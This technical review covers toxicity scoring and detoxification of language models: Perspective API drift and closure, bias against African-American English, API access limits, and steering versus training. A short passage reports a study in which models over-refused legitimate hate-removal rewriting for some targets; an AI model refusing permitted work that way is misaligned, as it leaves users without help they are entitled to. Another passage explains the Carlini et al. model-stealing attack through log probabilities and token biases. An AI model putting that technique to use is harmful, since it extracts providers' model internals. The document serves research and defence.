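Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, and it warned users that scores could change without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. They report that the number of openings labelled toxic fell by 49 percent, although the counts in their table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46 percent. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be mixed, though the comparison doesn't show which version was more accurate.

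They also rescored the output of the 37 models in HELM, which was only about six months old. The share of texts scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, even though the text being scored was the same. The least toxic models hardly moved.

Published detoxification results changed as well. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method from 2022, fell from 0.33 to 0.24 within months of publication. Relative to the other methods, however, UDDIA now looked worse, and further training on non-toxic text looked better. Most of the others, including DExperts, GeDi and PPLM, kept nearly the same relative positions, so comparisons between those three are fairly safe if the same version scored them all. But a researcher who scores a new method today and copies old scores for the methods it is compared with gives the new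 method an unfair advantage.

Rescoring only the continuations creates another problem, because the openings keep their labels from 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic openings, probably because only the worst openings still counted as toxic.

### What happens after the closure

Jigsaw says it is closing the service on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. It offers no help with moving to another service.

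Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, through Perspective and released the scores of 5.9 million texts. Each score comes with the date of the query, the nearest available substitute for a version number. Nobody can use the archive to score the output of a new method, so from January 2027, new results can't be compared on equal terms with those in the previous section's tables. A classifier trained to imitate the archived scores would learn Perspective's errors too. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparison. For new work, they prefer human labels or open classifiers with fixed versions.

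### Learning and grading from the same labels

An auxiliary model can share errors with the tool used to measure toxicity, such as Perspective. Suppose 30 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and Perspective misses 10 of them because the insults are veiled. It also wrongly flags 20 harmless texts about gay people, so it counts 40 toxic texts in all. An auxiliary model with the same errors would prevent those 40, and measured toxicity would fall to zero. But the 10 toxic texts that Perspective missed would remain, and the auxiliary model would have prevented 20 harmless ones.

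Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and give DExperts as an example, saying that its training labels came from Perspective's scores. But DExperts and rectification's classifier both learned from human ratings collected for Jigsaw competitions, which makes the evaluation somewhat less circular. Such labels usually follow the same annotation scheme as Perspective's own training data, so any mistakes the scheme encourages can affect both the detoxification methods and Perspective.

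Filtering with one model and grading with another doesn't make the scores fully independent of the filter. Welbl and colleagues filtered with a BERT classifier and graded with Perspective, but the classifier was trained on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, also used for a competition. Human ratings are the better check, and they showed smaller advantages for rectification and DExperts than the automatic scores did.

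### Text by and about minority groups

The most direct evidence that steering harms minority dialects comes from Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They steered GPT-2 Medium with GeDi, using a small model trained on Civil Comments, and measured GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets. Each tweet had a version in African-American English and an equivalent in what they call White-aligned English. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. As they increased GeDi's exponent ω, the ratio rose to almost 400, which means the steered model became very unlikely to write ordinary African-American English.

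Crowdworkers noticed the difference too. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of unsteered GPT-2. All the detoxified models changed the subject more often after African-American openings than after White-aligned ones. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often after the African-American openings.

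Words that name minority groups had a similar effect. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often mentions minorities, so a model learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of abuse. This explanation fits the results and earlier research on the datasets, but they left retraining on better labels for later work. Part of the effect could also come from the move from comments to tweets. Rectification learns from similar comments, so it probably has the same weakness.

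Welbl and colleagues found related problems when they filtered training data with Perspective. The filtered models became worse at predicting text about women than text about men, and among the ethnic groups, their predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. Perspective still scored some of the most strongly filtered model's texts above 0.5, and 30 percent of those contained the word "gay".

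The evaluation also compared human ratings with Perspective scores across dialects. Before filtering, 72 percent of African-American openings and 59 percent of White-aligned ones led to at least one high-scoring text in 25 attempts. After filtering, the shares were 22 and 14 percent. Human raters found similar toxicity in both dialects, at 11 and 10 percent before filtering and 2 and 4 percent after it. This mismatch is weaker evidence of bias in Perspective than it seems. If every text carries the same independent risk, 72 and 59 percent correspond to about 5.0 and 3.5 percent per text, and 100 human-rated texts per group were too few to detect such a small gap.

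A small rise in perplexity doesn't show that a method treats groups fairly. Suppose a filter accepts only one in ten texts that mention women but accepts all other texts. By a bound that Welbl and colleagues prove, perplexity on a 100-token text about women would rise by at most 2.3 percent.

Recent work finds the same biases in newer tools, though it tests classifiers and language models rather than steering. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored African-American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English. Base models can also add to the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that they often continued African-American English in standard English, even after an attempt to correct this.

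Rewriting text instead of steering its generation doesn't avoid the bias either. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine language models to remove the hate from hateful texts. The models refused more often when the hate targeted a nationality, religion or political ideology.

### Implied insults, quotations and reclaimed words

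HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, contains hateful and harmless uses of the same words. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, for example, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack. The four systems in the original test wrongly flagged most of the sentences with reclaimed slurs, but they almost never flagged harmless swearing.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The harmless sentences included counterspeech, which quotes or mentions hate to oppose it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The last three columns show the probability that a system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. For the word list and the annotators, which give only yes or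 no, the columns show the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones.

| System | Harmless flagged, English | Hateful missed, English | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
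| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers | – | – | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The toxicity classifier is the most similar of the five to the tools that train auxiliary models, and in English it was barely better than guessing. The larger models did much better in most languages, but not in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin script. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems. The last three models in the table were designed to check requests to chatbots rather than to find hate speech. The sentences are deliberately hard, so error rates on ordinary text should be lower.

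Steering inherits these errors through its training labels, which is probably also why rectification was weak against threats.

Quotations cause a further problem, even with perfect labels, because a steering program has to act before the text is finished, while a judge can read all of it. Suppose the base model is about to quote an insult and would go on to condemn it 20 percent of the time. The first word of the quotation then has a value of 0.2, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.3 removes it, even when the condemnation would have followed.

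Whether a reclaimed word is acceptable depends on the speaker. Welbl and colleagues argue that language models have no identity and so shouldn't use such words, though they accept that this would be wrong for some applications. An obvious example is helping someone write in their own voice.

### What replaces Perspective

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind its "latest" label, much as Jigsaw could change Perspective. Guard models such as Llama Guard take a written definition of harm as part of their input. This makes the definition visible, but studies that use different definitions will get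 different results.

Many people now use general language models as judges. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among forum operators, recommends replacing Perspective with a general model and some automation. Such a judge can read the opening, the conversation and a description of the speaker, which Perspective couldn't, so it could recognise counterspeech that a classifier would flag.

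Language models have their own biases as judges. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists four from earlier research: models favour the answer they see first, longer answers, and answers from their own model family, and they are less reliable in languages with little training data. The first matters only when a judge compares two texts, but the others could affect toxicity scores. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found several even in strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

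Dialect may also remain a problem. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models were generally more biased against dialect than against standard German with random errors, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the bias. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes checking whether toxicity judges agree with people and are consistent across languages and dialects. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should also publish its exact version and instructions, or their results will be as hard to repeat as Perspective's.

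Perspective can also miss toxicity in languages other than English. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual counterpart of RealToxicityPrompts, showed that models write more toxic text in languages with fewer resources, but it also used Perspective to score the text. When language models judged the texts in RTP-LX, a test set covering 28 languages, they had trouble recognizing subtle harm such as microaggressions.

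Rankings of languages can also reflect chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has the same 10 percent error rate in ten languages, testing it on 100 texts in each will still show an average gap of 9 percentage points between the best and worst results.

### Steering by each user's own ratings

A better judge would still have to apply somebody's idea of what is offensive. Coroi (2026), in *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lets each user's past ratings decide. The ratings come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each user and each of six kinds of toxicity, Coroi calculates a weight:

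w(c) = Σ d(p) T(c, p) / Σ d(p),

where T(c, p) is the toxicity of answer p in category c, and d(p) is how much the user disliked it, from 0 to 1. Detoxify scores the 20 most likely next tokens at each step, and the program lowers each token's log probability by

α Σ w(c) T(c, v),

where the sum runs over the six categories and T(c, v) is the score of the text with token v added.

Coroi tested three versions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, aiming to match the Perspective scores of an answer the user had accepted earlier. The average error fell by 15 to 21 percent, and speed fell by about half. The changes also followed individual preferences to some extent. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the typical agreement between a user's weights and the reductions was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for another user's weights.

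However, the error was already tiny. In the version with the largest improvement, it fell from 0.011 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. That version uses α = 30,000, so with a weight of 0.03, a 0.001 difference in Detoxify's score cuts a token's probability by about 60 percent relative to other tokens. The classifier's errors could easily be larger than 0.001.

The weights are also hard to interpret, because PRISM's participants mainly rated how helpful the answers were. A user who hates threats but never saw one gets a low weight for threats. Coroi notes that a high average weight may only mean that a user saw a lot of toxic text, yet one version of the method turns steering off for those users on the assumption that they tolerate it. Nobody asked users whether they preferred the steered answers. The method personalises only how strongly each kind of toxicity counts, so it still relies on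 Detoxify and Perspective to identify toxic text, and these classifiers share known biases about text that mentions minorities.

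## Do hosted models expose what these methods need?

Hosted models mostly no longer expose what these methods need. In 2021 and 2022, researchers could steer GPT-3 through OpenAI's API because it returned log probabilities and would continue any text they sent. OpenAI returns no log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic doesn't let users write the beginning of Claude Fable 5.1's answers. Some of OpenAI's smaller models still return log probabilities, but only with their reasoning turned off.

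### Steering one token through an API

To steer a hosted model token by token, a user needs four things:

- log probabilities for enough candidate tokens to include some acceptable ones;
- a way to add a chosen token to the answer and have the model continue from there;
- an auxiliary model that can score the base model's tokens, which is easiest if the two models share a vocabulary;
- calls that are fast and cheap enough to make one for every token.

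Suppose the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The user's program sends this to the API and requests one token, along with the log probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates. The API returns the list and a token, perhaps "her", which the program discards. The program then runs the auxiliary model on the user's computer, adjusts the 20 log probabilities, rescales them so that the probabilities add up to one, and draws a token itself, perhaps "his". It sends the text again with "his" added and requests the next token.

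Each call has to include the whole text so far, so the cost grows quickly. With a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 200, the program sends about 120,000 tokens, 240 times as many as an ordinary request. Providers that store and reuse repeated prompts charge less for this, but the answer still takes a minute if each call takes 0.3 seconds. The standard toxicity test, with 10,000 openings and 25 continuations of 20 tokens each, would take up to 5 million calls.

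### Experiments on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues steered Ada, a version of GPT-3, with DExperts, which adds the difference between the predictions of a clean small model and a toxic one to the main model's predictions. They could see and sample only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of prompts that led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent, and the average maximum toxicity fell from 0.53 to 0.29. When the same two models steered GPT-2 Large, its share had fallen from 52.0 to 12.8 percent, so the 100-token limit did not visibly weaken the method.

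Rectification's developers used a larger, 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The API normally returned only five log probabilities per step, but OpenAI gave them 100 on request. They set the probability of every other token to zero. They used greedy decoding to save computation. The table shows the results on the 1,225 openings that reliably lead to toxic text.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Threats |
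|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no steering | 53.8% | 16.2% |
| Up to four drafts | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Rectification, ε = 0 | 20.8% | 15.3% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.2 | 9.7% | 12.8% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 4.9% | 7.5% |

Without a threshold, rectification removed less toxicity than redrafting and barely reduced threats. With a threshold of ε = 0.3, it did better than redrafting on both measures. The developers suggest that rectification worked better on GPT-3 than on GPT-2 XL because GPT-3 offers a wider variety of tokens after a toxic opening. If so, the result may depend on the special access, because the variety helps only if the program can read them.

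Han and colleagues used value-augmented sampling to teach GPT-3.5 to search for homes through a programming interface, a task unrelated to toxicity. They collected GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 requests and trained a one-billion-parameter value model to predict which responses would succeed. At each step, their program considered only GPT-3.5's five most likely tokens, added the value estimates to their scores, and chose the token with the highest total.

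Steering raised the success rate from 62.8 to 84.5 percent when the prompt included a worked example, but only from 17.4 to 27.9 percent when it didn't. It prevented 58 percent of the failures in the first case and 13 percent in the second. One possible reason is that the example made GPT-3.5 more likely to rank the right token in its top five, and steering can only choose from those five.

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" introduced proxy-tuning, which transfers the effect of training from a small model to a large one, and also applied it to GPT-3.5 to update the model's knowledge of recent events. Neither experiment on GPT-3.5 measured toxicity, so the evidence for detoxifying a hosted model comes from GPT-3 and from lists of 100 candidates.

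### When every visible candidate is bad

A short list of visible tokens causes the most trouble after a toxic opening. Suppose the five visible tokens hold 80 percent of the probability and have an average value of 0.15, meaning a 15 percent chance of an acceptable ending, and the highest value among them is 0.20. Half of the remaining probability belongs to hidden tokens with a value of 0.90, and the other half to hidden tokens with a value of 0.15.

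With the full distribution, a value filter with a cut-off of 0.3 would keep only the good hidden tokens, and the risk of a toxic ending would be 10 percent if the base model wrote the rest unsteered. With five candidates, even the best choice has a risk of 80 percent. This is slightly worse than the 77.5 percent risk without steering, because ordinary sampling sometimes picks a good hidden token. Rectification with ε = 0.3 would delete all five candidates, leaving no token to sample.

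Users can get around this if the provider allows token biases, which are numbers added to tokens' logits before sampling. A user can give the five visible tokens large negative biases and repeat the call to see the next five. The API then rescales the probabilities, so if the excluded tokens held 80 percent, a token shown at 25 percent originally had 5 percent. Twenty such calls would reveal 100 candidates, but at twenty times the price. OpenAI's reasoning models, at least up to GPT-5.2, reject token biases.

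Twenty candidates are probably enough for ordinary openings. When RAD steered GPT-2 Large on non-toxic openings, going from 20 candidates to 50 made little difference to toxicity. Nobody has run the same comparison on a hosted model with very toxic openings, where all 20 candidates are more likely to be unacceptable.

### What providers return now

| Model | Candidates with log probabilities |
|---|---|
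| GPT-3, in the experiments above | 5 by default, 100 by special request |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None |

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers using the GPT-6 family should remove all requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they never return log probabilities. The limit of 20 comes from *Chat*, OpenAI's reference page for its chat interface. If the model produces a token outside the top 20, the API reports its log probability as −9999, which indicates only that the token was unlikely.

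The documented limits don't always match what users get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned log probabilities for up to five candidates per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one, but gave a server error when asked for two or more. One is not enough for steering, because the program needs alternatives to choose from. In a later test, a request for 20 worked on GPT-5.4, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Older models that don't reason can be more dependable, and a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 worked on GPT-4.1 nano.

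Google offered log probabilities for Gemini but later withdrew them for Gemini 3.X models. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, published by Google in July 2025, explains how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives per token on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had stopped working overnight for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, who raised the issue again in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that log probabilities still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reply on the forum described the change as intended and said that log probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". Another user noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface had no settings for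 log probabilities.

Users who run an open-weight model on their own or rented hardware avoid these limits because they control the sampling program. A company that hosts an open-weight model may still restrict access. Before choosing a host, a user would need to check how many log probabilities it returns and whether it can continue an unfinished answer.

### Continuing an answer can matter more than seeing probabilities

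The second requirement, that the model can continue from text the user supplies, gets less attention than log probabilities, but some steering methods need only this. For example, to apply a value filter with a cut-off of 0.3, a program requests the next 30 tokens from the model and uses a value network to estimate the value after each one. It deletes the first token whose value is below 0.3 and everything after it, then has the model continue from the remaining text.

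If the new token also fails, the program requests another. Every request draws from the same next-token distribution, and the program accepts only tokens that pass. The accepted tokens therefore keep their original proportions, as in a value filter that sees the whole distribution. Resampling also avoids the problem of a short list, because repeated draws can produce any token. In the example above, one draw in ten would give a good hidden token, so the program would need about ten draws.

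This also needs far fewer requests when most text is harmless. If the filter rejects three tokens in a 200-token answer and each replacement passes at once, the program makes at most ten requests instead of 200. The provider tokenizes the shortened text again and may split it differently. Cutting only at the ends of words reduces this problem.

GPT-3's interface suited this approach because it continued whatever text it received. OpenAI's chat interface instead takes a list of messages and returns a new response, so an unfinished answer in the list looks like an earlier message rather than text to continue. A user can ask the model to carry on from the last word, but the model may start again, change the wording or comment on the request.

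Anthropic used to let users supply the first words of Claude's answer, a feature called prefilling. In its migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic warns that prefilling causes an error, as it did with Claude Fable 5, and recommends system prompt instructions instead. Users can ask for polite language in these instructions, but they can't use them to make the model continue from a particular word. Without another way to continue an answer, users couldn't steer these models token by token even with a complete list of log probabilities.

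### How hidden reasoning gets in the way

Reasoning models generate a long text before they answer, and the provider usually hides most or all of it. The probabilities of the first visible token depend on that text. If a program requested one token at a time, the model might reason from the beginning on every call and reach a slightly different plan each time. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, a 200-token answer would take 200,000 tokens of reasoning.

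A provider could avoid this by letting the user keep the reasoning fixed and change only the answer, but Anthropic has become more restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can't edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a block of reasoning during a conversation. The rule also applies to new accounts on several other models, including Claude Opus 5.5. A program that reused the reasoning but rewrote the conversation around it would break this rule.

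Turning off reasoning solves both problems where the provider allows it, but it makes the model less capable. Users cannot turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.1. The models that are easiest to steer from outside are therefore seldom the most capable.

Reasoning could also make steering less effective. By the time the model starts its answer, its reasoning may have already determined the content, leaving the alternatives to an offensive remark with very low probabilities. A filter on the visible answer can still block the remark, but it can't change the reasoning that led to it.

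### Why access narrowed

Anthropic says it introduced its rule on reasoning to protect against distillation, training a new model to imitate another's output. Log probabilities make imitation easier because a list of 20 also shows how likely the main alternatives to each token were, while ordinary text shows only the token the model drew. Preventing distillation is therefore a plausible reason for OpenAI and Google to withhold log probabilities, but neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason.

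Log probabilities can also reveal facts about the model itself. A language model turns its final hidden state into logits by multiplying it by a fixed matrix:

z = W h,

where h is a list of d numbers and W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If d is 4,096, the logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, however large the vocabulary. Someone who collects 5,000 lists of logits from different prompts can therefore work out d, the model's hidden size. Using log probabilities instead of logits subtracts one constant from each list, which adds at most one more way to vary. The same lists also reveal W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

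Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20, they recovered the whole matrix for two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and showed that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. Returning only a short list of log probabilities doesn't prevent the attack if users can set token biases, because a large positive bias brings any chosen token into the list. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

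Access to both log probabilities and biases lets an outsider reconstruct the matrix, but a user would need the same combination to look beyond a short list of bad candidates. A provider that blocks the attack by preventing users from combining the two therefore also makes steering harder. Providers have another reason for caution, since the same access can be used to steer a model toward harmful text.

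### When the two models split words differently

Rectification and DExperts both need an auxiliary model that shares the base model's vocabulary. This requirement was easy to meet for GPT-3, which split text in essentially the same way as GPT-2, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's later models use other vocabularies, so an auxiliary model built on GPT-2 is not compatible with them.

When the scoring model and the base model split words differently, the simplest solution is to score text instead of tokens. Han and colleagues' value model came from the Pythia family, which splits words differently from GPT-3.5. Their program could append each of the five candidates to the text and let the value model split the result in its own way. This works best when candidates are whole words. If the base model proposes "gra", the next token could turn it into "grab" or "grateful", and the scoring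 model may never have been trained on text that stops there. RAD's weaker results on LLaMA suggest that such mismatches can hurt performance.

A newer approach converts both models to a shared alphabet. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), Hayase, Liu and colleagues turn a model that writes tokens into one that predicts the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. In the report's opening example, "her" has a probability of 46.3 percent and "his" 28.1 percent, so the next word starts with "h" 74.4 percent of the time. After an "h", the next letter is "e" 62 percent of the time and "i" 38 percent.

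Any two models converted to predict one letter at a time can work together, and Hayase and colleagues use this for proxy-tuning across different vocabularies. But a letter's probability is a sum over all the tokens that could produce it, and a list of 20 candidate tokens gives only part of that sum. The method therefore works better with models that return the full distribution than with hosted ones.

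### When the provider returns only text

A user who can't see probabilities or continue an answer can still ask for several answers and choose one. In the GPT-3 experiment, generating up to four drafts reduced the toxic share from 53.8 to 17.5 percent. Rectification reduced it much further, to 4.9 percent, but generating several drafts works through any API that accepts the same prompt more than once.

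Drafting several answers is also much cheaper through an API than steering, unless the provider charges very little for repeated input. Steering requires a separate call for each token, and each call resends the prompt and the answer so far. With a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer, steering takes about 120,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, while four drafts take 2,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. When users run the models themselves, steering takes less computation than drafting, because a small auxiliary model needs less than a second draft from a large base model.

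OpenAI's chat interface can return several answers to one request, although its reasoning models have not always supported this. It can also return scores from OpenAI's moderation model along with the generated text, so the user may not need a separate classifier. These scores cover more kinds of harmful content than toxicity. A program that uses them to choose among answers would need a different judge to evaluate the results.

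Drafting can fail when nearly every draft is toxic. A user can then reword the prompt or have a second model rewrite the answer, both of which need only text. MAAD takes the second approach, turning a toxic response into one that fits a cleaned prompt.

### Changing the prompt's embeddings instead

The method of Saglam and Kalogerias, called TIDE, needs no probabilities because it changes the prompt's embedding vectors instead. Let X be the matrix of these vectors and T(X) the toxicity score of the text that the model writes from them. TIDE tries small random changes to X and estimates which direction raises toxicity:

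g = (1/N) Σ [(T(X + μU) − T(X)) / μ] U,

where the sum runs over N random matrices U, and μ sets the size of the changes. If a change makes the text more toxic, it pulls g toward itself, and if it makes the text less toxic, it pushes g away. TIDE then moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction from g. A limit on the angle between the new and original embeddings keeps the prompt from drifting too far. The process repeats until the toxicity score falls below 0.5, or for at most ten rounds.

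Saglam and Kalogerias tested this on the challenging openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with a temperature of 0.1 and three continuations per opening. The table shows their results for GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Openings that led to toxic text | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.9% | 0.59 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 0.30 | 7.5 |
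| RAD, β = 50 | 12.0% | 0.21 | 5.5 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 4.6% | 0.13 | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.16 | 5.5 |

At about the same perplexity as RAD with β = 50, TIDE left much less toxic text. But the 0.3 percent partly reflects its stopping rule, because TIDE stops once Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the test counts texts that Perspective scores above 0.5. The gap is smaller in average maximum toxicity, which is a fairer comparison. TIDE also did better than the other methods at similar perplexity when the researchers scored the results with Detoxify, a different classifier, so the improvement isn't only an effect of using Perspective for both stopping and evaluation.

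Some of the improvement may come from generating many continuations. For Llama 3.1 8B, each round used 16 random changes plus the current prompt, so three rounds produce 51 continuations. A 12-token prompt for this model has about 49,000 embedding values, so 16 random changes can give only a rough estimate of the best direction in which to change them. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that a rough estimate is enough. They didn't compare TIDE with drawing 51 ordinary continuations at a higher temperature and keeping the least toxic, a comparison that would show how much the estimated direction adds.

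TIDE is also slower than RAD, taking up to about 9 seconds per prompt compared with roughly 1. At a temperature of 1, the share of toxic outputs fell to zero, but TIDE had to average several continuations for each estimate because the scores were noisier.

A user also can't avoid the need for embeddings by translating the changed prompt back into words. When Saglam and Kalogerias tried this, they always recovered the original prompt exactly, because the useful change is too small to correspond to different words. TIDE therefore can't be used through OpenAI's chat interface, which accepts written messages but not embedding vectors. It is practical mainly for people who run an open-weight model, and they could also use RAD or a method based on hidden states.

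### The provider can always steer its own model

None of these limits affects the company that runs the model. The company has the full next-token distribution and can train an auxiliary model with the right vocabulary. It can also run both models on the same servers, so it needs no separate network call for each token. It could steer the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, or use the model's hidden states, which helped with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1.

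A provider could offer steering as a setting, for example by letting customers choose a cut-off for a value filter that runs on its servers. Customers would then get safer text without seeing log probabilities. Letting them supply their own scores for each token would be more flexible, but would reveal some of the same information as log probabilities. With greedy decoding, a customer could raise one token's score until the model produced it, and the increase needed would show how far its logit had been below the highest one.

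## How does steering at decoding time compare with training the model?

Training is usually the better main protection for a company that owns its model and serves many users. A trained model doesn't need a second model and can learn to recognize what a user is asking for. Steering is more useful to people who can't retrain the model, or who want a stricter standard than its developer chose. In tests on GPT-2, the best methods of each kind reduced toxicity by about the same amount. Few tests have compared the two on newer models.

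### Ways to train a model away from toxic text

The simplest training method is domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which continues the model's original training on text that a classifier has rated non-toxic. This gives the model more examples of clean writing but no signal about what to avoid.

Reinforcement learning uses a score instead. The model writes continuations, a classifier or reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring text more likely. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). To keep the model close to its original version π₀, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward r(y) of a text y:

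adjusted reward = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The average of the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence between the two versions. PPO therefore aims for the same balance between reward and distance as the whole-text optimum described earlier, with λ = 1/β. Steering recomputes the adjustment at every token, while PPO stores it in the weights.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler procedure. The model writes continuations, Perspective scores them, and a program sorts them into five equal groups from most to least toxic. Each group gets its own marker token. The model trains on all the texts, each with its group's marker in front, and is penalized for departing from the original model. It then writes new continuations after the marker for the least toxic group, and the cycle repeats. Users of the finished model always put that marker first.

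Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor new text from the model. It trains on pairs of responses in which people preferred y_w to y_l, and minimises the average of

−log σ(β log[π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π₀(y_l)]).

This makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the original model, and the other one less likely.

Developers can also clean the training data. The oldest approach is to delete toxic documents, but Welbl and colleagues found that this makes models worse at predicting text about some minority groups. A newer method, discussed below, rewrites toxic passages instead.

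### Toxicity tests on GPT-2

The rectification experiments included DAPT, which trains the model further on clean text. DAPT reduced the share of toxic openings that led GPT-2 to write toxic text from 83.2 to 54.8 percent, while rectification at its strongest setting reduced it to 18.5 percent. DAPT did better on milder tests, cutting the share from 32.3 to 14.8 percent with non-toxic openings and from 13.9 to 2.3 percent with no opening. The 2.3 percent result was better than every setting of rectification except the strongest. Training on clean text seems to change what the model writes by default more than how it responds to toxic openings.

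A second trained model in the same experiments learned from texts that each began with a code marking them as toxic or non-toxic, much like GeDi's small model. Giving it the non-toxic code barely reduced toxicity, and 80.0 percent of toxic openings still led to toxic text.

Lu and colleagues compared Quark and PPO with earlier methods on GPT-2 Large. The table shows the share of openings that led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. WritingPrompts is a collection of story ideas that neither Quark nor PPO used in training.

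| Method | Type | RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic openings | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| DAPT | Training | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| GeDi | Steering | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| DExperts | Steering | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| PPO | Training | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Quark | Training | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Quark and PPO had two advantages. They trained on 85,000 other openings from RealToxicityPrompts, while DExperts learned from online comments. Their training reward was also the Perspective score, the same measure of toxicity used in the test. Their good results on WritingPrompts show that they had learned more than the style of the training openings, but those results were also measured with Perspective.

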